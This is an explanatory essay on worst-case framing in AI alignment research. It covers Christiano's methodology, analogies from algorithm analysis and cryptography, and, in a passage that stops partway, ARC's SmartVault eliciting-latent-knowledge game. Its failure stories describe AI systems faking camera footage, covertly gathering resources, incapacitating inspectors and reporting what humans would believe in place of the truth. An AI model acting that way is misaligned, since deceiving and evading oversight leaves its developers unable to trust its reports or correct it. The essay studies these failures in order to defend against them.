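# Worst-case framing in AI alignment and the claim that it makes the problems tractable

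## What the worst-case method is and what is claimed for it

Worst-case framing is an approach to research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their operators intend. A researcher who adopts it accepts a training method only if it works in every situation that nobody can rule out as implausible, however unlikely. Its best-known advocate is Paul Christiano, a learning theorist who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works largely in this way. Christiano and his colleagues hold that this stricter requirement can make the research easier, even though stricter requirements normally make a problem harder.

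In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano defined alignment, or more precisely "intent alignment", as the property that an AI system is trying to do what people want it to do. The definition concerns the system's aims rather than its competence, so a system that tries to help but makes mistakes is still aligned.

This property is hard to secure in machine learning because developers do not write a system's behaviour line by line. They choose a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights) and a way to score its outputs. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. The score does not determine how the network computes those outputs, so two networks can agree on every training example and differ elsewhere. For example, one may report what is true while the other reports what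 a human checker would believe. As long as the checker makes no mistakes during training, both get the same score.

A method that works on today's models may fail on later ones. In the ARC report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry that a strategy suited to AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to find another. Their example is any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people. Experiments may give little warning, because the failure requires abilities that the models available for testing do not yet have.

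### The criterion

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, focuses on egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding this depend on detailed empirical facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. Christiano's intuition is that developers should be able to avoid egregious misalignment however those facts turn out. He therefore looks for competitive algorithms for which "we can't tell any plausible story about how they lead to egregious ...".

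Christiano and colleagues require a proposal to be competitive with an "unaligned benchmark", the ordinary way of training the same system without regard to alignment. A competitive method needs only a little more computation than the benchmark, and the model it produces runs about as fast and does its original task about as well. Without this condition, the problem has a trivial answer, which is to train nothing powerful. Christiano also told Filan that he wants competitive methods because he fears a world in which safe systems lose out economically to unsafe ones. He added that some of his colleagues worry less about this because they expect people to accept slightly slower or less capable systems if the alternative is catastrophe.

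A little notation shows how this differs from the usual kind of assurance. Let A be a training algorithm and let s be a situation, meaning a description of what networks learn, how they generalise and what world they act in. Let F(A, s) equal 1 if A yields an egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive system in s, and 0 otherwise. Then the two kinds of guarantee are:

- Worst case: for every s in S, F(A, s) = 0.
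- Average case: for s drawn from D, the probability that F(A, s) = 1 is at most δ.

Here S is the set of plausible situations, D is a probability distribution over situations, and δ is the failure rate the developer will tolerate. Suppose all situations are equally likely and a method fails in one in a thousand of them. It meets an average-case guarantee with δ set at 1 percent but fails the worst-case test.

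The worst-case statement is a harder standard to meet, but one reason it could be easier to work with is that it requires only deciding which situations belong in S. The average-case statement requires knowing D, the probability of each situation, and nobody has much data on that for AI systems that do not exist yet.

However, the formula differs from Christiano's own wording. The formula covers all plausible situations, while his condition requires only that researchers have tried to think of a failure and found none. They could meet that condition even if the formula were false, because they might have overlooked a failure.

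### Proposing an algorithm and telling a failure story

Christiano alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might work and looking for a counterexample. A counterexample is a plausible, internally consistent story in which the algorithm unambiguously fails.

His first illustration is a simple form of training on human feedback. One model learns to predict what an AI system's cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Once trained, the system searches for a plan whose predicted video would earn a high rating.

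In the failure story, the predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model can predict but people can't see, and enough influence makes it possible to hack the cameras to show a convincing fiction. Because a fiction can look better than any future the system could really bring about, the search settles on a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to fake what the cameras show.

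Christiano thought this was fairly likely to happen eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off. The odds hardly mattered for his purposes. He saw no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to set plain human feedback aside and look for something better.

A short story can hide a contradiction, so the next step is to fill in details, such as which configuration files the system alters and what innocent-looking email enlists an outside attacker. Sometimes the details show that the story is impossible. Another example in *My research methodology* concerns imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand well enough to make predictions with it themselves. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its training data from the simulated computer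 that stores the data. Nothing in training would then favour a model that also connected the atoms to familiar things. This story was impossible because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. He then tried a less extreme version, in which the AI uses concepts that are merely alien to people, and found the same difficulty, so he returned to repairing the algorithm.

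If nobody can fault an algorithm, the researcher adds detail, because a precise algorithm is easier to attack than a vague one. If nobody can fault the precise version either, someone should implement it and see how it behaves. If every known algorithm fails, the researcher designs a new one around the recorded failures or rechecks the failure stories for an inconsistency. While rechecking, the researcher may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules out a troublesome story and that others can then dispute. Christiano told Filan that he reduces each story to its simplest parts, often a few lines of pseudocode for what the network might be computing, and first designs an algorithm for that case alone. He also said that he is "pretty lax" about plausibility at this stage.

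People assume the worst for different reasons, and the reasons support different conclusions. Against an intelligent opponent, the assumption is a prediction, since the opponent will look for the weakest point and use it. When most of the available options are bad, it is also a prediction, but only as strong as the proportion of bad options. Christiano assumes the worst as a way of solving a problem, not as a forecast: an algorithm that copes with the hardest version also copes with the easier ones, so he need not find out in advance which version is real. Evidence that camera tampering is rare would count against a prediction of it, but would not stop Christiano from using the story. These reasons are easy to confuse in AI alignment because different ones apply at different moments. Gradient descent is not an opponent searching for networks that will harm their users, so if dangerous networks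 are rare among those it might produce, the risk of getting one is correspondingly small. But a deceptive network that does emerge from training may well behave as an opponent, and then a single unguarded weakness could be enough for it to succeed.

### The three claimed benefits

Advocates of worst-case framing claim that it gives researchers a clear criterion for success, lets them make progress on paper before capable systems exist, and produces solutions that can be combined and scaled without new testing each time. The first two claims are firmly grounded in what Christiano and ARC wrote, but the third goes further than they did.

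*Eliciting latent knowledge* states the claim about success most plainly. Christiano and colleagues hope that their procedure will end either with a training strategy that appears to work on paper, and is therefore ready for practical tests, or with a case that defeats every strategy they can think of. They reject a strategy after a single failure. They leave border cases for later and concentrate on unambiguous failures, in which a model gives a clearly wrong answer to a simple question despite having the knowledge to answer correctly.

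Targeting egregious misalignment helps here. Christiano, replying to critics in the comments on *My research methodology*, compared it to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes a computer log every keystroke and send the log to a remote server. Careless code may well allow this, but the result is so far from what anyone wanted that a programmer can hope to rule it out completely. He thought few failures were like that. Lawbreaking in general, for example, seemed to him hard to avoid, though some grossly negligent kinds might be avoidable for the same reasons.

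Even so, the criterion is much clearer about when to reject an algorithm than about when to accept one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked in the same discussion how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to justify returning to the search for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. Under that rule researchers can reject an algorithm quickly, but they have no definite point at which to accept one, only a longer and longer period without a counterexample. Christiano concedes that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", especially about what makes a story plausible. His defence is that early cryptographers also worked with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret before they arrived at exact definitions.

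Christiano gives two reasons why the worst-case method allows progress on paper. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice, so each round of research is short. And because the algorithm has to work in every plausible case, researchers can study simple or extreme cases that are easy to reason about. Christiano and colleagues add that they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one, and that they can study problems that current models are too weak to exhibit. They consider this last point especially important because there may be little time between when experiments on such problems become easy and when the world needs the answer.

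Critics object that the stories involve networks nobody expects to see, such as one that derives all its beliefs from a list of axioms. Christiano replies that real networks will probably do something similar among many other things, and that he knows of no alignment scheme that works only if the network is complicated. He argues that a larger, messier network is more likely to have a given desirable feature in some part, but less likely to have it in every part. The reply is reasonable, but it does not cover methods that rely on some regularity in how real networks learn. A worst-case researcher would discard such a method even if the regularity held in every system ever built. ARC accepts this drawback, conceding in a short statement of its methodology that the approach may entirely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. The value of the second benefit therefore depends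 on how many good methods rely on such regularities, which reasoning on paper cannot settle.

Christiano's essay comes closest to the third benefit when it says that the method can find algorithms with a good chance of working in the future, even if researchers do not know what AI will look like or how fast it will advance. He reasons that they will already have considered a very wide range of possible failures. Christiano and colleagues state a stronger ambition, which is to find strategies that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn. Scaling is thus part of the original case. Christiano does not list combination among his reasons. That idea comes from computer science, where a component that works on every permitted input can go into any program that respects its requirements.

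The stronger claim includes freedom from renewed testing, which goes beyond *My research methodology*. At best, Christiano expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, not a proof of safety. He allowed that experiments could still reveal failures nobody had anticipated.

He also expected most schemes to depend on quantities that only experiments can determine. For example, a theoretical argument might show that an aligned version of a training problem is harder by a bounded amount, but it matters a great deal whether it is 1.01 times as hard as the original or 101 times. Someone has to measure that overhead and track how it changes with scale. Other parameters are easier to settle. If a scheme requires models to be able to do a certain task, and the models of 2021 could do it, later models very probably can too.

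After the theoretical work, developers would still have to write and debug the code, collect the data, and deal with the differences between an idealized training process and the ones that laboratories use. Christiano guessed that this applied work would exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude, even if the theorists found a very good algorithm. He wanted both kinds of work done in parallel, partly because he saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter.

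Christiano is cautious because of the gap between the formula and the condition. A proof that F(A, s) = 0 for every s in S would cover future models without further tests, as long as those models fell within S. His procedure produces only a record of failed attempts to find an exception. This evidence grows stronger as more people try and fail, but researchers would still need to examine the next system.

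### The odds, and a second way to win

Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent, which he considered high enough to justify the gamble. He told Filan the odds were roughly even that a good algorithm for aligning something like deep learning exists. He called his reasons for such estimates a "soup of optimistic intuitions". One of them is that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often turn out to have either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists. Another is that modern machine learning is based on simple algorithms that look good in theory and scale well in practice.

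Christiano thought that people in two camps expected him to work on his method for years without progress and then give up. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with a very pessimistic view of alignment, think it unlikely that anyone can align a system resembling today's deep learning. Many researchers at AI companies would be surprised if well-trained systems acted against their developers, and some of them would rather collect data than theorise. Christiano told Filan that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know if the theory was not progressing. ARC was still pursuing theory in 2026, when one of its researchers said its main work was estimating from a network's weights how often the network would fail catastrophically.

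Christiano argues that the search could be worthwhile even if it finds no algorithm. When all his algorithms look doomed and he has no new ideas, he tries to combine the separate failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition". It would produce a hard case, a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable, and could show which extra assumptions about real networks any workable method has to make. He compares this to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Theorists have learned a good deal about why that question is hard to answer.

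This second route makes the method a more attractive research bet but also a harder one to judge. If a solution and a well-understood obstacle both count as success, the evidence against the method would be a long period of work that produces neither, which is what the doubters predicted.

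## How worst-case guarantees work in algorithm analysis and cryptography

Theoretical computer scientists were designing for the worst case long before Christiano applied the practice to alignment. They usually look for a limit on an algorithm's running time that holds for every input of a given size. Cryptographers look for schemes that withstand every attacker with a given amount of computing power. These guarantees let an engineer build a large system from parts and work out a guarantee for the whole from the guarantees for the parts. How much of this carries over to alignment depends on why it works in these two fields and where it stops working.

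### Where the inputs come from

Quicksort is a common method for sorting a list. It picks one item as a "pivot", splits the rest into items smaller and larger than the pivot, and then sorts each group the same way. Suppose the pivot is always the first item. If the list arrives in random order, quicksort makes on average fewer than 2n ln n comparisons for n items, or about 28 million for a list of a million. If the list is already sorted, every split leaves all the remaining items on one side, and quicksort makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a list of a million.

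The average is correct only for lists in random order. In practice the list often comes from another program, and programs often produce lists that are already sorted. A programmer who relies on the average is therefore making an assumption about that other program, perhaps without noticing. Mergesort, another sorting method, needs at most about n log₂ n comparisons on any list, which is 20 million here, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which program supplies the list.

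A simple way to fix quicksort is to choose each pivot at random. The expected number of comparisons then stays below 2n ln n for every list of n items, sorted or not, because the randomness comes from the algorithm instead of the input. An average is much safer to rely on when the user generates the randomness than when they have to assume the input is random.

### Averages inside larger systems

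An average can mislead even when the inputs do follow the assumed distribution. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on most inputs of length n but takes 2^n steps on a fraction 2^-n of them. Its expected running time is

(1 − 2^-n) · n + 2^-n · 2^n ≤ n + 1.

Now suppose a second program calls this algorithm, and the second program's cost is the square of the algorithm's running time, perhaps because it compares every step in a log with every other step. Its expected cost is

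(1 − 2^-n) · n² + 2^-n · (2^n)² ≥ 2^n.

With n = 30, the algorithm takes about 31 steps on average, while the caller takes more than a billion. The slow inputs add only one step to the algorithm's average, but they account for nearly all of the caller's. A worst-case limit prevents this. If the algorithm never takes more than n² steps, the caller never takes more than n⁴.

In 1986 Leonid Levin proposed a definition of average-case efficiency that partly fixes this problem. Roughly, an algorithm is efficient under his definition if some fixed root of its running time has a small average. The caller in this example qualifies, since the square root of its running time averages at most n + 1. Squaring the running time therefore doesn't stop an algorithm from being efficient under Levin's definition, but the definition still assumes that the inputs come from the stated distribution.

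A search can break that assumption. Suppose an AI system proposes plans, and 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful in a way that the scoring misses. Someone who carries out a single random plan runs a risk of 0.01 percent. Someone who draws 10,000 independent plans and carries out the one with the highest score runs a much larger risk if harmful plans score highest, as the plan to fake the camera footage did in Christiano's story about human feedback. The search then returns a harmful plan whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability

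1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent.

To bring this down to 1 percent, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in a million, or about one in ten million if the search were ten times as large. So nobody can say which failure rate is acceptable without knowing how hard later users will search.

This doesn't require an attacker, because optimisation tends to lead to extreme cases by itself. Linear programming, for example, maximises a weighted sum within linear limits, and the best solution almost always lies at a corner of the permitted region. However, the 63 percent figure depends on harmful plans scoring highest. If they scored no better than the rest, choosing the top plan would leave the risk at 1 in 10,000.

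Small failure rates also accumulate in systems that do no searching. Suppose a mortgage application needs twelve outside services, each up 95 percent of the time. If their outages are independent, all twelve are up together about 54 percent of the time (0.95^12). For the application to be up 95 percent of the time, each would have to be up about 99.6 percent of the time.

If twelve services are each down 5 percent of the time, their outages can cover at most 60 percent of the time in total. An engineer can therefore guarantee that all twelve are up together at least 40 percent of the time, without knowing how the outages are related. Probabilistic guarantees can be combined this way, but the allowance for failure grows with every part. If every part works on every permitted input, there is no allowance to add up. Such a guarantee covers only the program's logic, so a service with flawless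 code can still lose power.

### A pessimistic assumption that simplifies the problem

Cryptographers also assume the worst because it makes a problem easier to state. The inventors of public-key cryptography wanted two people to communicate privately even if an eavesdropper read every message between them, including the ones they used to set up their code.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper reads everything they send. In a toy version, Alice and Bob openly agree to use the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, divides 5^15 by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 and get the same remainder, 2. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19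 but neither of the secret exponents. She could find them here by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long and well chosen.

For most conversations, it is too pessimistic to assume that someone is listening to every message. But a realistic assumption would need estimates of who taps which lines and when, and these would differ between users and change over time. The pessimistic assumption needs no such estimates and can be stated in one short sentence. Any method that works under it also works when fewer people are listening. If no method had worked, cryptographers would have learned that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers off the line. Christiano tolerates unlikely failure stories for much the same reason.

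Assuming the worst imposes little burden in cryptography, but that is not true everywhere. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the cryptographer and security writer Schneier (2010) argued that it leads to bad decisions, badly designed systems and bad security. He complained that people had begun speculating about what could possibly go wrong instead of estimating what was likely to. His main example was airport security, but he also mentioned refusing to fly because planes crash and locking children indoors because predators exist. Such precautions are burdensome, so whether they are sensible depends on how likely the danger is, whereas encrypting a message that nobody would have intercepted takes very little effort. Christiano's requirement that a method be competitive keeps alignment closer to the encryption case, since it excludes precautions as burdensome as refusing to fly.

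Cryptographers, too, assume the worst about only some parts of a problem. Diffie and Hellman's method is secure only if recovering a secret exponent is hard for nearly all of the exponents that people pick at random. If it were hard for just a few, most users would be exposed. The method therefore relies on an average-case assumption, which is acceptable for the same reason as quicksort's random pivot. Alice picks the exponent at random herself, so no attacker can choose an easy one.

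The method also assumes that the eavesdropper only listens. An attacker who can alter messages can intercept Alice's 8 and Bob's 19 and send each of them a number of her own. She then shares one secret with Alice and another with Bob, so she can read every message before passing it on. Diffie and Hellman's reasoning about eavesdroppers remains correct, but Alice and Bob have no privacy. To prevent this, they also need a way to check who sent each number.

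### Guarantees that cover the surroundings

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The formal definition covers every efficient strategy the verifier might use, including dishonest ones. For each strategy, there must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that can convincingly imitate the conversation without the prover's help. The verifier could run the simulator itself, so it learns nothing from the real conversation beyond the fact that the statement is true.

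Around 1990 Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk showed that protocols with this property can lose it when they run in parallel. A simplified version of a textbook example shows how. The prover holds a secret, and also a private function f whose values look random to everyone else. At the start of a session the verifier chooses between two games:

- Quiz: the prover sends a fresh random question q and reveals the secret if the verifier replies with f(q).
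- Answer: the verifier sends any question q and the prover replies with f(q).

The verifier gains nothing from a single session, because it cannot pass the quiz, and the answer game gives it only a random-looking number. With two sessions open at once, it can choose the quiz in one and the answer game in the other. It copies the prover's question q from the quiz into the answer game, receives f(q), submits that as its answer to the quiz and receives the secret. This fails if the sessions run one after the other, because the verifier has to answer each quiz before it can start another session to get f(q).

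The guarantee covered every possible verifier, but only when the verifier dealt with one copy of the prover at a time. A worst-case guarantee for a component holds in a larger system only if the cases it covers include the way that system uses the component.

Ran Canetti built that context into the definition in 2001, in a framework called universal composability. He starts from an ideal service run by a party that everyone trusts. For a sealed-bid auction, this would be an auctioneer who collects the bids in private and announces only the winner. The designer wants a real protocol that does the same job without the auctioneer. Canetti represents everything else that might be running by an arbitrary efficient program, the environment. It chooses the participants' inputs, sees their outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. The definition is then:

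- For every attacker A on the real protocol there is a simulator S, acting on the ideal service, such that no environment can tell the real protocol with A from the ideal service with S.

Canetti proved that a protocol which meets this definition can replace the ideal service inside any larger protocol without making the larger one less secure. This composition result holds even when many copies run at once alongside unrelated programs, because the definition covers every environment.

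The broader guarantee is harder to obtain. In the same year, Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed that, without outside help, two parties cannot meet this definition even for commitment, a basic task that is the digital equivalent of putting a message in a sealed envelope. The help can be modest, such as a random string that both parties trust, and designers state it as an explicit assumption. Christiano's added assumptions about the world play a similar role.

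The same requirement applies to alignment guarantees that are meant to combine. A training method that yields a safe model in every situation where the model works alone could still yield an unsafe system when a company runs thousands of copies that exchange messages. To cover that use, the set S of plausible situations would have to include the other copies, the programs that call the model and the searches that people run over its outputs. This would make S larger and the problem harder.

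### From stories to definitions

Canetti could state a guarantee for every environment because cryptography already had precise definitions of attackers and protocols. Alignment has no comparable definitions. Christiano defends his approach in *My research methodology* by arguing that cryptography also began with informal stories, which grew into definitions such as semantic security.

The requirement that nobody can reverse an encryption method without the private key is too weak. Suppose a method meets this requirement but always turns the same message into the same scrambled text, and Bob uses it to send his vote, either "yes" or "no". Since anyone can encrypt with the public key, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches Bob's message. She learns his vote without reversing the encryption.

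Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali supplied a stronger one in 1982. Under semantic security, anything an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form, she could have worked out nearly as well without it. In an equivalent definition, the attacker names any two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one chosen at random, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker is right with probability noticeably above one half. The definition covers the voting story as a special case and also leads to the fix, which is to mix fresh randomness into every encryption so that the same word looks different each time. Researchers no longer had to think of each way information might leak, because the definition covered them all.

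Christiano also cites zero-knowledge proofs, where researchers worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define either. He adds that cryptographers still sometimes return to informal stories when they need a new notion of security.

He admits that most of theoretical computer science passes through this informal stage quickly and then works with exact definitions. He attributes this partly to taste, since the field has become less willing to do work that is hard to formalise, and partly to academics choosing tractable problems. He also points out that very few people have taken his approach to alignment, so the informal stage may not have been unusually long for the effort spent on it. That was a fair reply in 2021, but it becomes weaker with each year of work that produces no definition.

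The more serious difference is that a theorist can turn a vague worry about an algorithm into a calculation that anyone can check. For example, the theorist might ask what happens on a graph (a network of points joined by lines) that consists of two dense clusters with only two links between them. Suppose the algorithm explores the graph by moving at random from point to point. If each cluster has 1,000 points, all joined to one another, an algorithm that has settled into one cluster has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of crossing to the other at each step. If it takes 10,000 steps, it will therefore usually miss half the graph.

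Nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a graph, because too much is going on in the world. Christiano concedes that traditional theorists therefore have better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case, but he considers the difference one of degree. Theorists seldom write out the whole graph, and he thinks alignment researchers can specify the important parts of a story quite precisely. For example, if the story involves a network that reasons by logical deduction, they can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs, and then show why it leads to misalignment in a toy setting.

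This defence works better for the inside of the network than for the outside. Researchers can specify a proof search as exactly as a graph, but they can't do this for what human raters will fail to notice or how a plan might gain influence over a camera, and many of the failure stories depend on such things. Alignment researchers who disagree about whether a story is plausible may have no test comparable to running an algorithm on a disputed graph.

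Exact definitions also let theorists prove that a goal is out of reach, which matters for Christiano's hope of explaining why alignment might be impossible. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch described in 1989 how she and her colleagues worked on such proofs for networks of computers. They alternated between trying to solve a problem and trying to prove it unsolvable, switching whenever they got stuck, much as Christiano alternates between algorithms and failure stories. The database researcher Bailis, in *Worst-Case Distributed Systems Design*, explains that such proofs save engineers from arguing about whether someone's code is to blame for a slow system, because in many cases they show that no implementation could do better. A collection of failure stories is weaker than a proof because it shows only that certain algorithms fail, leaving open whether someone will find a better one.

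### Whether the worst case is easier

Alignment researchers disagree about whether worst-case assumptions make problems easier. Those who think they do point out that "everything goes as badly as possible" is about the simplest assumption anyone can make, and that proofs about the average case tend to be harder and to come later than proofs about the worst case.

The history of the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 to solve linear programs, supports them on this point. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which the method visits all 2^n corners of the permitted region. It took much longer to find a good explanation of why the method is still fast in practice. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that a version of it runs in polynomial time on average when small random errors are added to the numbers in the problem.

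A strict worst-case test can also rule out useful algorithms. Anyone who rejected every algorithm with a known bad case would have rejected the simplex method in 1972, although it was already solving industrial problems and still does. But the test also encouraged theorists to look for algorithms without bad cases, and in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found one that was fast both in theory and in practice.

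The no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning is a more basic objection. Suppose a learner must assign one of two labels to each of eight objects, which are described by three yes-or-no features. It sees the correct labels of five objects and has to predict the other three, which can be labelled in eight ways. If all eight labellings are possible, one of them will make all three predictions wrong, whatever the learner predicts. Averaged over the eight labellings, every learner is right exactly half the time. Good prediction in the worst case is therefore impossible unless something limits what the world can be like.

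The theorem can also be read as showing that the worst-case problem is too easy. If all methods have the same worst-case score, then every method is optimal by that standard, including brute-force search. Researchers can't use the standard to choose between methods, so they need some averaging to make progress. Both readings imply that a worst-case standard is useful only when something restricts the cases. Cryptographers, for example, limit the attacker's computing power, and Christiano considers only plausible failure stories.

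Changing the goal is another way around the theorem. Accurate prediction is impossible in the worst case, but low regret is achievable. Regret, as Westover, in *low vs high stakes alignment*, puts it in a set of informal notes, is how much worse a learner does than the best model in hindsight. Suppose a learner can follow any of N fixed strategies in each of T rounds and loses between 0 and 1 each time. It gives every strategy a weight, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and after each round reduces the weights of the strategies that did badly. With a suitable rate of reduction,

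expected total loss ≤ loss of the best strategy + √(T ln N / 2).

The limit holds for every sequence of losses fixed in advance. With 100 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the extra loss, or regret, is at most about 152, which is 0.015 per round. If every strategy does badly, the learner does badly too, but its regret stays small.

Alignment might be more like achieving low regret than predicting accurately. An aligned system can be wrong about many things as long as it does not turn against its developers. The competitiveness requirement is also relative, like regret, because it compares a method with the unaligned benchmark in the same situation. The analogy suggests that the goal is sensible but does not show that it is achievable.

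Regret is also unsuitable when a single mistake can be fatal. A total regret of 152 over 10,000 rounds is harmless if it consists of many small losses, but the same limit would allow a hundred rounds that each lose the maximum. Westover describes a harder case, in which a catastrophe requires 100 preconditions and none of them is harmful alone. A learner that counts only the harm done so far would record no loss until the last precondition was in place. Westover suggests counting each precondition as a harm but is unsure whether this solves the problem.

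People disagree partly because they use "easier" for two different tasks. One is finding the method with the best worst-case score, and the other is finding a method that scores high enough to be useful. The first can be easier than finding the method with the best average, because only each method's worst situation matters, whereas an average depends on every situation that could occur. But the best worst-case score may still be too low to be useful. Suppose one method scores 10, 90 and 90 in three equally likely situations, and another scores 20 in all of them. The second method has the better worst-case score, but if a system needs an average score of 60 to be worth using, only the first qualifies.

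The other task is to find a method that meets a fixed standard c, and here the order of difficulty is certain. For any distribution D over the situations in S,

the minimum of U(A, s) over S ≤ the average of U(A, s) under D.

A method that scores at least c in every situation also scores at least c on average, but the reverse need not hold. Any solution to the worst-case problem therefore solves the average-case problem too, so the worst-case problem cannot be easier to solve.

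Christiano's criterion sets a fixed standard, so his claim that the stricter demand helps must be about how people do research. Someone who wanted only an average-case guarantee could still work on the worst case as a tactic for rejecting ideas quickly. The tactic succeeds if a method without bad cases exists and people can find it, as happened with linear programming. If no such method exists, the tactic leads researchers to discard methods that would have been good enough.

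## The SmartVault problem, a research game played on paper

In ARC's December 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues used this tactic on a single problem from start to finish, recording each proposal and the story in which it failed. The problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is to train a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

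The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its owner doesn't know how to operate its many sensors and moving parts, so an AI system operates them. The system has the design from Christiano's story about human feedback. A predictor works out what the camera would show after each possible series of actions, and a search picks the series whose footage people would rate best.

The system can also fail in the same way, by choosing actions that swap the diamond for a fake or cover the lens with a picture of it. The owner could install more cameras or send someone to look. The authors think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because whether extra sensors would hold out against a far more capable system is an empirical question. In the worst case, the system incapacitates whoever is sent and writes that person's report itself.

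"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" instead proposes questioning the predictor. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, its calculations must somehow take account of the theft and the fake. So the paper adds a reporter, an extra output that uses those calculations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A truthful "no" is enough for the owner to reject the plan, even without understanding how the theft would happen.

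### Training on easy questions

The simplest way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer. A weak AI operates the vault in ways they can follow, and when it tampers with a sensor, it is clumsy enough for them to notice. People label these cases, and the developer hopes the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

To find a case where this fails, Christiano and colleagues had to specify how the predictor reasons. They assumed that it uses a Bayes net, a diagram of facts joined by arrows. An arrow from "a thief gets in" to "the diamond is missing" means that the probability that the diamond is missing depends on whether a thief got in. Inference means using the known facts and the rules of probability to work out how likely the others are. The predictor starts from the earlier footage and the planned actions and infers the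 rest, including the later footage. The people who label the data reason with a different Bayes net.

Suppose a person's net assigns a 1 percent chance to theft and a 1 in 1,000 chance to a stolen diamond still appearing on camera. Someone who sees the diamond in the footage should put the chance of theft at about 1 in 100,000. The predictor's net also represents a small screen that the planned actions would place over the lens, so it assigns theft a 99 percent chance, even though the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is stolen.

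Two reporters could come out of the training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. Here it reports a theft.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Here it answers that the diamond is safe.

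In the training cases people understand everything that happens, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people mislabel any cases, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not establish which reporter gradient descent would find, and under its worst-case rule that is enough to reject the strategy. Even flawless labels are not enough if they cover only cases that people understand. A better strategy needs data on which the two reporters disagree, or some other reason for training to prefer the translator.

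### Three attempts at better data

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents the alternation between proposals and failure stories as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes how the predictor and the humans might think. The builder says which reporter should then emerge, and the breaker describes a bad one that could emerge instead. If the builder can't find a flaw in the breaker's story, the breaker wins the round.

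The human simulator was a counterexample to the builder's first strategy, so the builder next proposed having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the data. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates the observer then gives the wrong answer and is penalized in training.

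The breaker replied with a reporter that uses only human concepts but applies them more thoroughly than any human. It checks for all 100 flaws and finds number 9. Perfect inference is often infeasible, so this reporter does the best it can. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is wrong as well. Again, no training example favours the translator. Later the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no human knows about. The improved simulator has no concept for this and reports that all is well. Replacing the observer's labels with a better-informed person's had extended what the data covered, but only to the limits of human understanding.

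The builder therefore tried to extend human understanding with AI assistants, which could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results so that people kept up with what the predictor had learned. Researchers have suggested several ways to train trustworthy assistants, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes many possible problems with these methods but assumes for the sake of argument that they work. If a counterexample still holds under this assumption, making the assistants more honest won't fix it.

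This time the breaker's story was that gradient descent and human science might need different amounts of computation to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the predictions, whether or not anyone can understand them, while scientists make changes they understand. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares a more powerful version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. If so, a competitive method would run out of computation before the assistants had taught people everything the predictor had learned. The vault's AI could then tamper with the camera in a way that relied on what people had not been taught.

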